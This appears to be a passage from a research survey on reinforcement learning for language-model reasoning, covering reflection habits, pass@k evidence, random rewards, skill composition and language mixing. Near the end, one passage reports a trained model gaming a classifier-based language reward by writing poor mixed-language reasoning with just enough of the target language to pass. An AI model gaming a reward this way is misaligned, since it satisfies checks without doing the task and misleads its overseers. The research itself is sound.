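Gandhi and colleagues tested the influence of pretraining text by changing it. They selected OpenWebMath documents that contained the four habits and others that showed almost none, then had a Qwen model rewrite both sets as questions followed by reasoning and an answer. Each set had 8.3 million tokens. They continued pretraining Llama-3.2-3B on one set or the other, then trained it with reinforcement learning on Countdown. The model trained on the habit-rich text performed about as well as Qwen, while the other improved little. Since the same model rewrote both sets,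 Qwen's general style can't explain the difference.

Qwen is weaker evidence of what a model learns from human text alone. In *SimpleRL-Zoo*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) attribute its early reflective behaviour to the large amount of synthetic data (text written by models) in its pretraining. Liu and colleagues suspect that Qwen's mathematical models were pretrained on questions joined to their answers. Qwen's pretraining may therefore have included some of the training that other developers leave for later.

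### When training makes a rare habit common

The strongest evidence that reinforcement learning creates reflection comes from a model outside the Qwen family. Zeng and colleagues trained ten base models with GRPO on about 8,000 mathematics problems each, and used GPT-4o to identify reasoning habits in the models' answers to harder problems. In Mistral-Small-24B, verification and backtracking rose from nearly 0% of answers to about 50%, which they describe as reflection emerging "from scratch". Verification and listing cases also became three to four times as common in Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-Math-7B, so the 3-billion-parameter Llama's failure to develop the habits on Countdown does not generalise to every Llama model or task.

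In the same experiments, Qwen-2.5-7B and Qwen-2.5-32B showed these habits from the start, and the habits changed little as accuracy rose. Similarly, when Yeo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, its score on MATH rose from 52.0% to 77.4%, but it used "wait", "recheck" and "alternatively" no more often than before. Accuracy can evidently improve without more reflection, and whether reflection increases depends strongly on the base model.

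A behaviour reported at "nearly 0%" may still occur occasionally. The DeepSeek-R1-Zero run sampled 512 answers at each step. If a behaviour appeared in 0.6% of them, the rate Zhu and colleagues measured in their small Qwen model, about three answers per step would contain it. A test of a hundred answers could easily miss a behaviour that rare, but over thousands of steps the reward would have many chances to reinforce it. The Mistral result is therefore compatible with sharpening, though confirming sharpening would take many more samples from the Mistral base model.

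Sharpening can still make a large practical difference. Someone who asks a model one question benefits much more from a useful habit that appears in half of its answers than from one that appears once in two hundred. Researchers separately compare pass@k to study whether such gains extend to problems that the base model cannot solve in many attempts.

A stronger objection to the view that the base model already had everything is that training may teach the model to connect steps it could already perform separately, which would be a new skill and not just sharpening. In one of the Mistral traces that Zeng and colleagues print, the trained model substitutes its first solution into the original expression, finds that it fails, writes "let's try another possibility" and arrives at the correct answer. Success here depends on doing several steps in the right order, each using the result of the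 last. A base model might occasionally perform every step and still rarely connect them. Zhu and colleagues looked only for the start of such a sequence, while Essential AI selected the errors and usually supplied the interruption. Neither experiment measures how often a base model completes the whole sequence unprompted.

### Does reflection lead to correct answers?

The objection is convincing only if the trained models' checking is effective. In Liu and colleagues' comparison, DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reflective answers were often no more accurate than its others. D'Aliberti and Ribeiro examined a much larger set of traces. In their 1.5-billion-parameter model, traces with a change of strategy were correct 2.57% of the time, compared with 16.44% for the rest, but more than four-fifths of those changes came from sliding-block puzzles, which the model almost never solved either way. On mathematics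 alone, the figures were 14.4% and 32.7%. When d'Aliberti and Ribeiro compared attempts at the same problem, this gap shrank from about 18 percentage points to about 8, so much of the apparent harm came from the model changing strategy more often on problems it tended to fail. The rest could be because the model changed strategy after an attempt had already gone wrong.

A cleaner measure is whether the answer changes. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) collected 3,427 traces from each of eight reasoning models and used another model to find every candidate answer in each trace. They treated the text between consecutive candidates as a reflection. More than 90% of reflections left the answer unchanged, and usually less than 2% corrected a wrong answer. The models used 16.8% to 47.8% of their tokens after the first candidate answer, which raised accuracy by only 1.4 to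 3.5 percentage points.

*Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) reports an even smaller benefit for DeepSeek-R1. Checking after the first answer fixed only five failed answers, all by correcting the formatting. Most checks repeated the earlier reasoning and added little that could expose a mistake.

These two studies concern checking that comes after a complete answer. If a model reflects and corrects a sign error before reaching its first answer, Kang and colleagues would count that as part of the first attempt. One of their training experiments also suggests that later reflection might help a model learn, even if it rarely corrects a wrong answer. They fine-tuned two models on correct traces cut off after one to six candidate answers, keeping the total number of training tokens the same. The models trained on the longest traces were 4.05 percentage points more accurate on average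 than those trained on the shortest. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 points of that gain, and later reflection for only 0.3. Kang and colleagues suggest that traces with more reflection show a model several ways to solve the same problem.

Other evidence is more favourable to reflection. *Understanding Aha Moments* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) found that models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output became less certain as Countdown puzzles grew harder, while ordinary assistant models showed no clear pattern. The paper argues that reflection in a human-like tone also helps models avoid "reasoning collapse", in which a trace gets stuck repeating itself or breaks into a mix of languages. But the two groups of models were trained differently and differed in much more than tone, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of reflection.

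*Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) gives clearer evidence that backtracking helps, though in models that reason through internal activations and write no trace. The researchers recorded which answer to a multiple-choice question the model favoured at each step. They counted a reversal only if the model held one answer for at least three steps, then held another for at least three and finished with it. Reversals occurred in 32% of cases, and accuracy in those cases was 34% higher than in the others. In 72% of reversals, the model abandoned the wrong option closest in meaning to the question, which suggests it was moving away from a superficial match. However, only 52% of reversals ended at the correct answer. The result shows that backtracking can be useful without reflective words, but it does not show that written backtracking works equally well.

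### Separating effective from empty reflection

Researchers in 2026 have tried to assess reflections individually, since an average can hide a few valuable ones among many that do nothing. *Teaching Large Reasoning Models Effective Reflection* (2026) defines a reflection as effective if it contributes to a correct solution, either by correcting an error or by confirming sound reasoning. Its Effective Reflection Ratio is the share of reflections that meet this definition. Confirmations are difficult to assess because, if the answer was already correct and stays the same, it is hard to say what the reflection contributed.

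*When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026) avoids this difficulty by measuring how a reflection changes the chance of success. If three in ten continuations reach the correct answer before the model writes a reflection, and eight in ten do afterwards, the reflection helped, regardless of its wording. In tests on competition problems with repeated rounds of reflection, some rounds raised the pass rate sharply, while others left it unchanged or lowered it. Of two models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, the 7-billion-parameter model produced more of the very helpful reflections than the 1.5-billion-parameter one.

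Counting words is much less informative. *Stop Unnecessary Reflection* (2026) reports that accuracy falls as models use more words such as "wait" and "alternatively", but that models also use these words more on complex problems. Harder problems could therefore cause both the extra words and the failures. A model can also keep checking after it stops putting the checks into words. Late in training on Countdown, Gandhi and colleagues' Qwen model stopped writing remarks such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high" and simply tried one combination after another until it found the answer.

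Whether a reflection is useful may depend on when it happens. When d'Aliberti and Ribeiro prompted their small model to reconsider its mathematics answers, it corrected 50,574 wrong answers and changed 23,500 right ones to wrong. The benefit was greatest where the model's token probabilities had shown the most uncertainty. Without prompting, however, the same model was less likely to change strategy in its more uncertain mathematics traces, so its spontaneous changes were poorly matched to where reconsidering helped most.

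## Can this training add abilities that the base model lacked?

Sharpening may explain why trained models solve more problems, as well as why habits such as checking become more common. A base model that fails a problem on its first attempt might solve it on its fiftieth, and training may only make it succeed sooner. Researchers test this by giving the base model and the trained model many attempts at the same problems.

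### How pass@k works

The usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers to a problem is correct. If each answer is correct with probability p, independently of the others, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1 - p)^k$$

and a benchmark score is the average over its problems. Since p is unknown in practice, researchers sample n answers (with n at least as large as k), count the c correct ones and compute

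$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

The term after the minus sign is the share of possible selections of k answers that contain no correct answer. With two correct answers out of eight, 15 of the 70 possible selections of four contain neither, so pass@4 is about 79%.

A trained model can score higher than its base model when k, the number of attempts per problem, is small, and lower when k is large. Suppose a test has two problems. The base model solves the first in 10% of attempts and the second in 1%. Training raises the first figure to 90% and lowers the second to zero. With one attempt per problem, the base model averages 5.5% and the trained model 45%. With 256 attempts, the base model is almost certain to solve the first problem and has a 92% chance of solving the second, for an average of 96%, while the trained model averages only 50%. The base model first scores higher at k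 = 18. The trained model is still the better choice for anyone who wants a single answer, but it solves no problem that the base model couldn't, and it can no longer solve the second.

### Base models that catch up

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. For mathematics, they used Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and took most of the trained versions from Zeng and colleagues. They sampled up to 1,024 answers per problem. The trained models solved more problems at k = 1, but the base models overtook them once k reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about nine points ahead at k = 128.

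They also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves on 2,000 competition-style problems from the Omni-MATH collection, and tested it at intervals on those problems and 821 others.

| Training steps | pass@1, training problems | pass@256, training problems | pass@1, test problems | pass@256, test problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
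| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Training more than quadrupled single-attempt accuracy on the training problems but shrank the range of problems the model could solve. Part of the reason is that trained models give less varied answers, which hurts them when they get many attempts at each problem. But when Yue and colleagues raised a trained model's temperature until its output was as varied as the base model's, it still fell behind the base model.

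The base and trained models solved largely the same problems. On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. Its trained version solved 19, all among those 23. The overlap was slightly less complete in programming, where the trained model solved one listed problem that its starting model had missed.

Lucky guesses also raise scores at large k, because a mathematics grader checks only the final answer. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so random guessing would have about a 64% chance of finding the right one within 1,024 attempts. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to the hardest problems that the models had solved. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, the counts were five of six and four of six. The base models also caught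 up in programming, where a guess is very unlikely to pass a set of tests. Guessing probably inflates some scores, but it doesn't explain the crossover.

Yue and colleagues also make a weaker argument based on perplexity, which is low when a model gives high probability to each successive token. The trained model's answers had low perplexity under the base model, so they concluded that its reasoning paths already existed in the base model. But perplexity averages over tokens. If the base model gives 990 tokens of a 1,000-token answer a probability of 100% and each of the other ten a probability of 1%, the perplexity is about 1.05, close to the minimum of 1, yet the base model would produce that answer once in 10²⁰ attempts. The test also covered only two problems.

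### Gains from random rewards

If training mainly brings out what a model can already do, the reward may not have to be accurate. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO, giving each answer a 50% chance of a reward regardless of its content. The model's accuracy on a 500-problem MATH test rose by 21.4 percentage points from 49.4%. Rewarding correct answers raised it by 29.1 points, and rewarding selected wrong answers raised it by 24.1.

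Much of the gain seems to come from the model's habit of writing Python code. Before training, it did this in 65% of its answers, although it could not run the code and had to predict the output itself. Those answers were correct 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. Training on random rewards raised the share of answers with code to more than 90%. Making the untrained model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its accuracy by 15 points. The same opening lowered the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by 21.6 points. Random rewards did little for Llama and OLMo2 models or made them worse.

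Rewarding answers by coin toss can push a model in a consistent direction, even though the average advantage is zero for every kind of answer. Shao and colleagues attribute this to GRPO's clipping rule. Suppose the rule cuts off updates once a token's probability has changed by a fifth in either direction. A token with a probability of 1% reaches the upper limit at 1.2%. A token at 90% can never reach its upper limit, which would be 108%, but it can reach the lower one, at 72%. Clipping therefore limits some decreases in the probability of common tokens but none of the increases, so whatever the model already tends to write becomes more likely. When the researchers disabled clipping, the reliable improvement disappeared and results varied by chance.

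*Checking the Checkers*, a 2026 review, compares alternatives to this explanation. One is contamination, where the pretraining data included test problems. The review reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B can complete 54.6% of the problems in the 500-problem test from the first 60% of their text, while Llama-3.1-8B can complete 3.8%. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) accordingly proposes that random rewards switch the model to retrieving stored answers. On AIME 2025, which is newer than the models, Shao and colleagues found that the weak and random rewards changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +4.5 points, and correct rewards did clearly better.

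Contamination probably isn't the whole explanation either. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes random-reward training on prompts made of random tokens. When an instruction to solve the mathematics problem came before the random tokens, an OLMo-2 checkpoint's accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern. The training prompts contained no problem to remember, so the updates must have reinforced a general way of responding to the instruction.

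Random rewards provide no information about which answers are correct, so the gains they produce must draw on what the model had already learned. Accurate rewards may work differently. When Shao and colleagues rewarded correct answers, the model's use of code first rose and then fell as it became more accurate in ordinary language, which they take as a sign that it was learning something. But a large gain on a Qwen model is poor evidence of a new ability unless random rewards fail to produce a similar gain.

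### Teaching a model to combine skills

To avoid testing a model on material it had already seen in training, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, wrote 25 functions that alter a string of letters and gave them meaningless names such as func_16. For example, one function removes doubled letters, which turns "tiheass" into "tiheas", and another repeats the string, which can then turn "tiheas" into "tiheastiheas". Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct first learned each function separately by fine-tuning on its own correct solutions. The researchers then hid the definitions and used reinforcement learning on problems that applied two functions one after the other, with a reward only for the correct final string. They tested the model on functions that they had left out of this second stage.

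After reinforcement learning on two-function problems only, the model's accuracy rose from 5% to about 30% on three-function problems and from 1% to 15% on four-function problems. Reinforcement learning on single functions brought accuracy on those to about 90% but left it near zero on problems with three or more. Fine-tuning the model on its own correct solutions to the two-function problems never raised its accuracy on three-function problems above 2.6%. In contrast to the pass@k results of Yue and colleagues, the trained model's lead over its starting point on five-function problems grew with k, from 4 percentage points at k = 1 to about 25 at k = 1,024.

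The training also changed the kinds of errors the model made. Before it, the model most often failed by ignoring part of the composition, for instance by analysing only one of the functions. Afterwards it never did so, and most of its errors were mistakes in applying a single function. The skill carried over to Countdown, the number puzzle that Gandhi and colleagues used. A model that had learned basic Countdown arithmetic solved about 17% of the three-number puzzles before reinforcement learning on strings alone, and 35% afterwards.

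Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, also controlled the pretraining. They trained a small model from scratch on an artificial grammar whose rules replace groups of letters with single letters. They then rewarded it for reducing a long string to the correct letter within 256 tokens. Applying the rules one at a time takes more than 256 tokens on the harder problems, so the model has to find a shortcut.

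The pretrained model failed to solve any of the 16 problems at each of the two hardest levels, with 1,024 attempts per problem. After reinforcement learning, it could solve problems at these levels within 16 attempts. Because the grammar is known, the researchers could check every step. If one rule turns "ae" into "c" and another turns "bc" into "a", then a single valid step can turn "bae" into "a". The pretraining data never showed such combined steps. They became more common after about 5,000 rounds of training and outnumbered single-rule steps by about round 12,500. Fine-tuning on successful attempts produced many more invalid shortcuts than GRPO did, because it trained the model to copy every step of a successful answer, including the bad ones. GRPO also lowered the probability of steps that were common in failed answers.

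Abdulsalam and colleagues found a similar effect in Qwen3-4B, a language model with ordinary pretraining, on a task that involved simplifying logic circuits. Within 16 attempts, the trained model found valid compressed solutions that its starting version rarely found in 1,024. Because the starting version sometimes found these solutions, sharpening could explain this result more easily than it could explain the artificial grammar result, where the starting model had zero successes.

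Other experiments test combining skills on tasks closer to ordinary mathematics. *Composition-RL* (2026) joins problems so that the answer to one is needed to solve the next. On chains of three problems, a 4-billion-parameter model trained on chains of two scored 69.4%, compared with 40.3% for one trained on separate problems. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, found that models trained on Countdown could handle more numbers than they had trained on and build expressions with unfamiliar structures. The models did worst on deep expressions with most of the operations on one side.

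### Why the results differ

As with backtracking, reinforcement learning can improve a model's ability to combine skills only if the model sometimes succeeds at it already. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to do arithmetic in an unfamiliar number system, then used reinforcement learning to train it on chains of three to five problems. The model improved substantially if its fine-tuning examples had included chains of two problems, but not at all if they had included only separate problems, even though it had every skill that the chains required. Krishnamurthy and colleagues acknowledge that this result is in tension with the string experiment.

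The starting points may explain the difference. The string model practised on pairs, the easiest combination, and it could already solve a few three-function problems. The arithmetic model went straight to chains of three or more, where it may have had no successes to reinforce. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) reports results that fit this explanation. On string problems that needed four functions, a model trained directly with reinforcement learning stayed below 3%. A model that first learned from examples of combining functions started at about 40%, and reinforcement learning raised it to about 50%.

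Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, trained five models and evaluated them on standard mathematics tests. Ordinary reinforcement learning changed average pass@256 by −0.5 points. They then had a stronger model write solutions to twenty problems at the limit of each model's ability, fine-tuned the model on those solutions and resumed reinforcement learning. After three such rounds, pass@256 was 9.8 points above its starting value. The models could solve more problems, but the gain depended on the stronger model's solutions, so it isn't evidence of what training on reward alone can achieve.

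The result also depends on the choice of test. In Yue and colleagues' run, Qwen2.5-7B had a pass@256 of 96.2% on 500 MATH problems before training, which left 19 problems on which it could show a new ability. Yuan and colleagues argue that a model has little incentive to learn a skill on tasks it can already solve with enough attempts. Unfamiliar tasks leave more room for learning.

The effect of training length is harder to judge. According to Abdulsalam and colleagues, *ProRL* (Mingjie Liu and colleagues, 2025) argues that prolonged reinforcement learning can make some problems solvable that extensive sampling of the base model never solved. In Yue and colleagues' run, more training reduced pass@256, but that run lasted only 450 steps and used one kind of problem. *Scaling Up RL* (2025), another paper on prolonged training, reports gains of 25.9% on difficult science questions and 22.0%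 on following instructions for a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The model had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's traces, so it wasn't a base model. It also did badly on simple algebra and arithmetic puzzles at first, partly because it formatted its answers poorly. A model that always gets the format wrong will score zero on pass@k for every k, even if it can do the arithmetic.

Even if a base model never solves a problem in testing, that is limited evidence that it can't. A model that solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts has about a 90% chance of failing all of the first 1,024. Successes that rare would still occur about 530 times in a training run as large as DeepSeek-R1-Zero's. Smaller tests give much weaker evidence. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) examines, among other tasks, questions about charts that the model failed twice before training and passed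 twice afterwards. This is a sensible way to choose examples of what changed, but it doesn't establish that the model lacked the ability before training, because a model with a 30% success rate fails twice in a row almost half the time.

### What a new ability is made of

Making a model more reliable at individual steps can make a whole task newly solvable. Suppose a problem needs five steps and a model gets each right 10% of the time. It solves the problem about once in 100,000 attempts, and its pass@1024 is about 1%. If training raises the success rate of each step to 50%, the model solves the problem about once in 32 attempts, and its pass@1024 is practically 100%. On a pass@k graph this looks like a new ability, although the model could already do each step some of the time. The string results could partly reflect this, since the starting model did sometimes combine functions correctly.

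Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, looked for the places in a solution where training makes a difference. Reinforcement learning had raised the single-attempt accuracy of Qwen3-4B-Base on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. The researchers let the base model write the solutions, but used the trained model's choice wherever the two models disagreed about the most likely next token. These substitutions, at about 4% of positions, recovered 90.5% of the gain. Making the base model begin with "Alright", as the trained model does, recovered 35% alone. Fixed rules for inserting words such as "Wait" could not replace the trained model's later choices.

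Zhang and colleagues also tried sharpening the base model directly, with a method that raises the probability of each whole answer to the fourth power and rescales the results. This did no better than taking the most likely token each time. However, this kind of sharpening is narrower than what reward can produce. If a wrong answer has a probability of 30% and the correct one 10%, the method turns odds of 3 to 1 in favour of the wrong answer into 81 to 1, whereas a reward for correctness would favour the rarer answer. They have therefore ruled out the idea that training only makes the model commit to what it already preferred. The base model can evidently carry out most of a solution, and training supplies a few decisions about its direction.

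A new ability therefore need not involve a new concept. Going from "bae" to "a" in one step is new behaviour, but it combines two rules that the model learned in pretraining. Pass@k cannot show whether the network now represents the combination as one item or still applies both rules internally and writes down only the result.

The same caution applies to the mathematical proofs that AI systems found in 2026. The proofs are new, so no model could have copied them from its pretraining data. But the systems combined pretraining, several kinds of post-training, many attempts and, in some cases, guidance from mathematicians. To isolate the contribution of reinforcement learning, researchers would have to test whether the same model without it fails to find the proofs when given the same tools, guidance and number of attempts.

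## Why do reasoning models mix languages, and does it help them?

A reward for correct answers doesn't depend on the language in which a model reasons. DeepSeek-R1-Zero sometimes mixed English and Chinese in a single trace. Its base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, learned mostly from text in these two languages, and *DeepSeek-R1* suggests that this "might be the cause" of the mixing when no reward discourages it. That would explain which languages the model mixes, but not why it switches between them partway through a problem.

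*Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* (Wang, Lange and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a model must count how many of the first hundred positive integers are divisible by 3, 4 and 5. It reasons in English until it finds that the least common multiple is 60. It then lists the multiples of 60 in Chinese, notes that 120 is too large, and returns to English to conclude that the answer is 1. Users of OpenAI's o1 described similar switches into Chinese soon after its release in 2024. But OpenAI showed them only a summary of the reasoning, so their reports are weak evidence of the model's original wording.

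### When mixing occurs

In *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*, Li, Xin and colleagues (2025) gave several models 500 MATH problems in both Chinese and English to find out which stage of training leads to mixing. They counted the problems on which a model changed language at least once, ignoring mathematical notation.

| Model | Training after pretraining | Switches on Chinese problems | Switches on English problems |
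|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | None | 14.8% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | SFT and human feedback | 8.8% | 0.0% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | Includes RLVR | 77.4% | 0.6% |
| QwQ-32B | Includes RLVR | 29.2% | 0.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | SFT and human feedback | 8.4% | 0.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | RLVR only | 10.9% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | SFT and RLVR, with a reward for using one language | 27.1% | 0.0% |

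In the Qwen family, the base model already switched languages sometimes. Training on human examples and preferences made switching rarer, probably because people mostly write and prefer answers in one language. The models trained with RLVR switched far more often. The DeepSeek models fit this pattern less well, since DeepSeek-R1-Zero switched less than DeepSeek-R1. Li and colleagues suggest that their sampling method may be responsible. They always took the most probable next token, so a Chinese word with a probability of 30% would never be chosen if an English word had 40%. They also caution that they can't isolate the effect of RLVR because the models differ in other parts of their training.

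Mixing also depends on the question. Wang and colleagues tested reasoning models in 15 languages and found the most mixing when the question was in neither English nor Chinese. Mixing increased with difficulty, for instance when logic puzzles had more characters, and was more common in science and mathematics than in other subjects. The final answers mostly stayed in the language of the question. Evaluations based mainly on final answers, which *Hidden Language Consistency Phenomena in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) criticises, can therefore miss the mixing.

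### How reward can spread a language

Li and colleagues also followed language mixing through a single training run, in which developers used GRPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's output. The share of its answers to English problems that mixed languages rose from 25% at the start to 86% at step 1,200 and 100% at step 1,800. Up to step 800, mixed answers scored higher on average than answers in one language (0.44 against 0.28 at the start), so GRPO would have reinforced whatever the mixed answers contained. At step 1,200, answers in one language scored higher, but the percentages are consistent with samples of 64 answers, which would leave only nine such answers to compare.

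A higher score doesn't show that mixing languages caused the success. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) built a case in which a language spreads only because it accompanies correct answers. They labelled multiple-choice questions A or B and fine-tuned a model to imitate two ways of responding. One reasoned in English, answered the A questions correctly and refused the B questions. The other reasoned in Chinese, refused the A questions and answered the B questions correctly. When they then rewarded correct answers to B questions, the model reasoned in Chinese more often and did worse on A questions. The reward didn't depend on language, and Chinese was no better suited to the B questions, which differed from the A questions only in their labels.

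Barzdukas and colleagues also analyse a simplified model that helps to test whether the lack of a penalty is enough to explain the spread of mixing. Suppose a model chooses among several fixed ways of answering, where w is the share of answers that use a given way, r is its average reward, and R̄ is the average over all answers. Training changes the score η that determines each share at the rate

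$$\frac{d\eta_i}{dt} = w_i\,(r_i - \bar{R})$$

If 50% of answers reason in English and 30% mix languages, all of them correct, and the remaining 20% are wrong, then R̄ is 0.8. The score for English rises at a rate of 0.5 × 0.2, or 0.10, and the score for mixing at 0.3 × 0.2, or 0.06. The more common habit gains faster even though the two are equally successful. On this model, mixing that started in a quarter of answers and brought no advantage would become less common relative to reasoning in one language. Mixing spread to every answer in the run that Li and colleagues followed, which suggests that mixed answers had some advantage, though it could have come from a style of reasoning that tended to accompany the mixing.

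### Rewarding a single language

When DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1, it added a language consistency reward, which it calculated from the words in the reasoning trace:

$$R_{\text{language}} = \frac{\text{number of words in the target language}}{\text{number of words}}$$

On an English question, a trace with 950 English words out of 1,000 would earn a language reward of 0.95. The 0.05 difference from a full score is small compared with the reward for a correct answer, but GRPO can magnify it. If four answers to a question are all correct and their language rewards are 1, 0.95, 0.95 and 0.95, their advantages are +1.73, −0.58, −0.58 and −0.58, the same as if only the first had been correct. The language reward has much less influence in groups that contain both correct and incorrect answers.

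DeepSeek tested the effect on a distilled model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. Without the language reward, consistency fell steadily during reinforcement learning. With it, consistency stayed stable, accuracy on the mathematics benchmark was about the same, and accuracy on the coding benchmark dropped slightly. DeepSeek accepted the drop because the traces were easier to read. Li and colleagues and Wang and colleagues cite the drop as a sign that mixing may be useful, but a slight loss on one of two benchmarks is weak evidence. Any additional reward can draw training away from accuracy, even if the behaviour it discourages has no value.

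The French company Mistral, however, reports in *Magistral* (2025) that it nearly eliminated language mixing while maintaining performance on reasoning tasks. Its early experiments without language constraints often produced a mixture of English, Chinese and Russian. To prevent this, Mistral translated a tenth of its English problems into six other languages and added 0.1 to the reward when a classifier judged that the problem, trace and answer were all in the same language. *Think Natively* (2025) reports that, after training for both accuracy and language consistency, two models gave correct answers in the user's language more often than their starting versions gave correct answers in any language. The extra training probably accounts for part of that gain, but the result shows that accuracy can improve without mixing.

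A classifier that assigns one label to a whole trace is easy to exploit. *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching* (2026) reports that when researchers combined the *Think Natively* method with a second reward based on a stronger model's judgement of the reasoning, the trained model often wrote poor reasoning full of Chinese and English words, with just enough of the target language to pass the classifier.

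### Forcing a model to use one language

A more direct test is to prevent a trained model from switching languages. At each step, researchers give every token from the unwanted language zero probability, so the model has to continue in the language they chose.

Li and colleagues did this with QwQ-32B-Preview. On the Chinese version of the MATH problems, the model was 90.6% accurate when free to switch, and forcing it to use only Chinese lowered accuracy by 5.6 percentage points. But on 118 fill-in-the-blank questions from the Chinese college entrance examination, the model did better when restricted to Chinese. Li and colleagues think it reasons better in Chinese on such questions, which are common in Chinese pretraining text, but switches to English anyway.

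They acknowledge that blocking tokens may do harm, because it can force a model into an unlikely continuation mid-sentence. The examination result shows that any such harm isn't always large enough to matter, so some of the loss on MATH probably comes from losing access to English. But that would show only that English is useful on those problems, not that alternating between languages is better than reasoning in English throughout.

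Wang and colleagues restricted three distilled DeepSeek models to particular scripts while they solved logic puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. For questions in Arabic, Hindi and Japanese, the models were considerably more accurate when they reasoned in Latin script or Chinese characters than in the script of the question. With Hindi questions, Latin script improved accuracy by at least 44%, and in one case more than doubled it. Allowing both Latin script and Chinese characters was no better than allowing only one. For questions in English, French and Chinese, the models did about as well in the question's own script as without restrictions, and worse when forced into the other script. Mixing languages therefore seems to help mainly when it moves the model into a language in which it reasons well.

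### Can a probe find the useful switches?

An average can hide both helpful and harmful switches. Li and colleagues generated answers with and without a switch at a given point, and called the switch beneficial if it turned a wrong answer into a right one, harmful if it did the reverse, and neutral otherwise. They forced some of the switches at points where the model was undecided between the languages. On MATH, about 8% of the switches were beneficial, 14% harmful and 78% neutral. On the examination questions, 14% were beneficial and 10% harmful.

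These proportions are hard to interpret. The model already solved more than 90% of the MATH problems, so a random disturbance would have many more correct answers to spoil than wrong ones to fix. Changing a single token can also change the rest of a trace, whatever language the token is in. To separate the effect of language from the effect of any disturbance, researchers would have to compare each switch with a change of wording in the same language.

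Li and colleagues then trained a probe, a small neural network that takes the model's activations as input, to predict which kind of switch was coming. During generation, the probe blocked switches it classified as harmful and forced ones it classified as beneficial. Over five random splits of the data, accuracy rose by an average of 1.62 percentage points on MATH and 2.92 points on the examination questions. The second gain is less than one question per test set, since each contained only about 24 questions. The probe may have found some useful switches, but this result only weakly supports Li and colleagues' conclusion that mixing is a deliberate strategy.

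### Human habits, shorter text and stronger languages

Many of the switches resemble those in human speech. In QwQ-32B-Preview's traces, Li and colleagues most often found a short phrase from the other language. For example, a Chinese sentence about dividing by zero uses the English word "undefined", which is less ambiguous than the Chinese alternatives. The model also used English for technical terms such as "Pythagorean identity" and for stock phrases such as "wait a minute" and "Final Answer". When it was stuck on a problem, it sometimes changed language completely, but often still failed to solve it.

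Lin and Jurgens (2026), in *Think Multilingual, Not Harder*, compared models' language habits with people's more broadly, using 7,000 traces from 15 models and questions in 18 languages. Like people who fall back on their stronger language, the models often quoted a question in its original language and reasoned about it in English or Chinese. Unexpectedly, they often reasoned mainly in Chinese about questions in Arabic, Hindi and Thai, though Chinese is unrelated to all three and uses a different script.

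Frequent switching doesn't seem to help. Lin and Jurgens found no significant relation between the density of switches and accuracy in their first set of traces. In a larger set of more than 80,000 traces, including some from models they had fine-tuned, dense switching was associated with wrong answers, while a more even balance of languages was associated with correct ones. The two associations are compatible because a trace whose first half is Chinese and second half is English is evenly balanced but switches only once. On one set of mathematics problems, *x1* (2026) reports a slightly larger net benefit when mixing increased (0.26%) than when it decreased (0.21%).

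Saving tokens is a less convincing explanation. "Undefined" takes one token and each of its Chinese equivalents takes two, but QwQ-32B-Preview's answers to the Chinese MATH problems averaged about 2,100 tokens and seven switches, so saving one token per switch would shorten them by only about 0.3%. Neither language consistently uses fewer tokens. The model used about 11,100 tokens per problem on the Chinese version of AIME 2024 and 6,700 on the English version, but on the examination questions it used 1,500 in Chinese and 2,500 in English. Rewarding accuracy also doesn't favour shorter answers unless a longer one would run into the length limit.

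The most plausible explanation is that pretraining leaves a model better at reasoning in some languages than in others, and outcome-based training doesn't penalise it for switching to them. When a correct answer includes a switch, GRPO can reinforce the switch along with the rest of the answer. This explains why models so often move towards English or Chinese, and why a small reward for consistency can stop the switching with little loss of performance.

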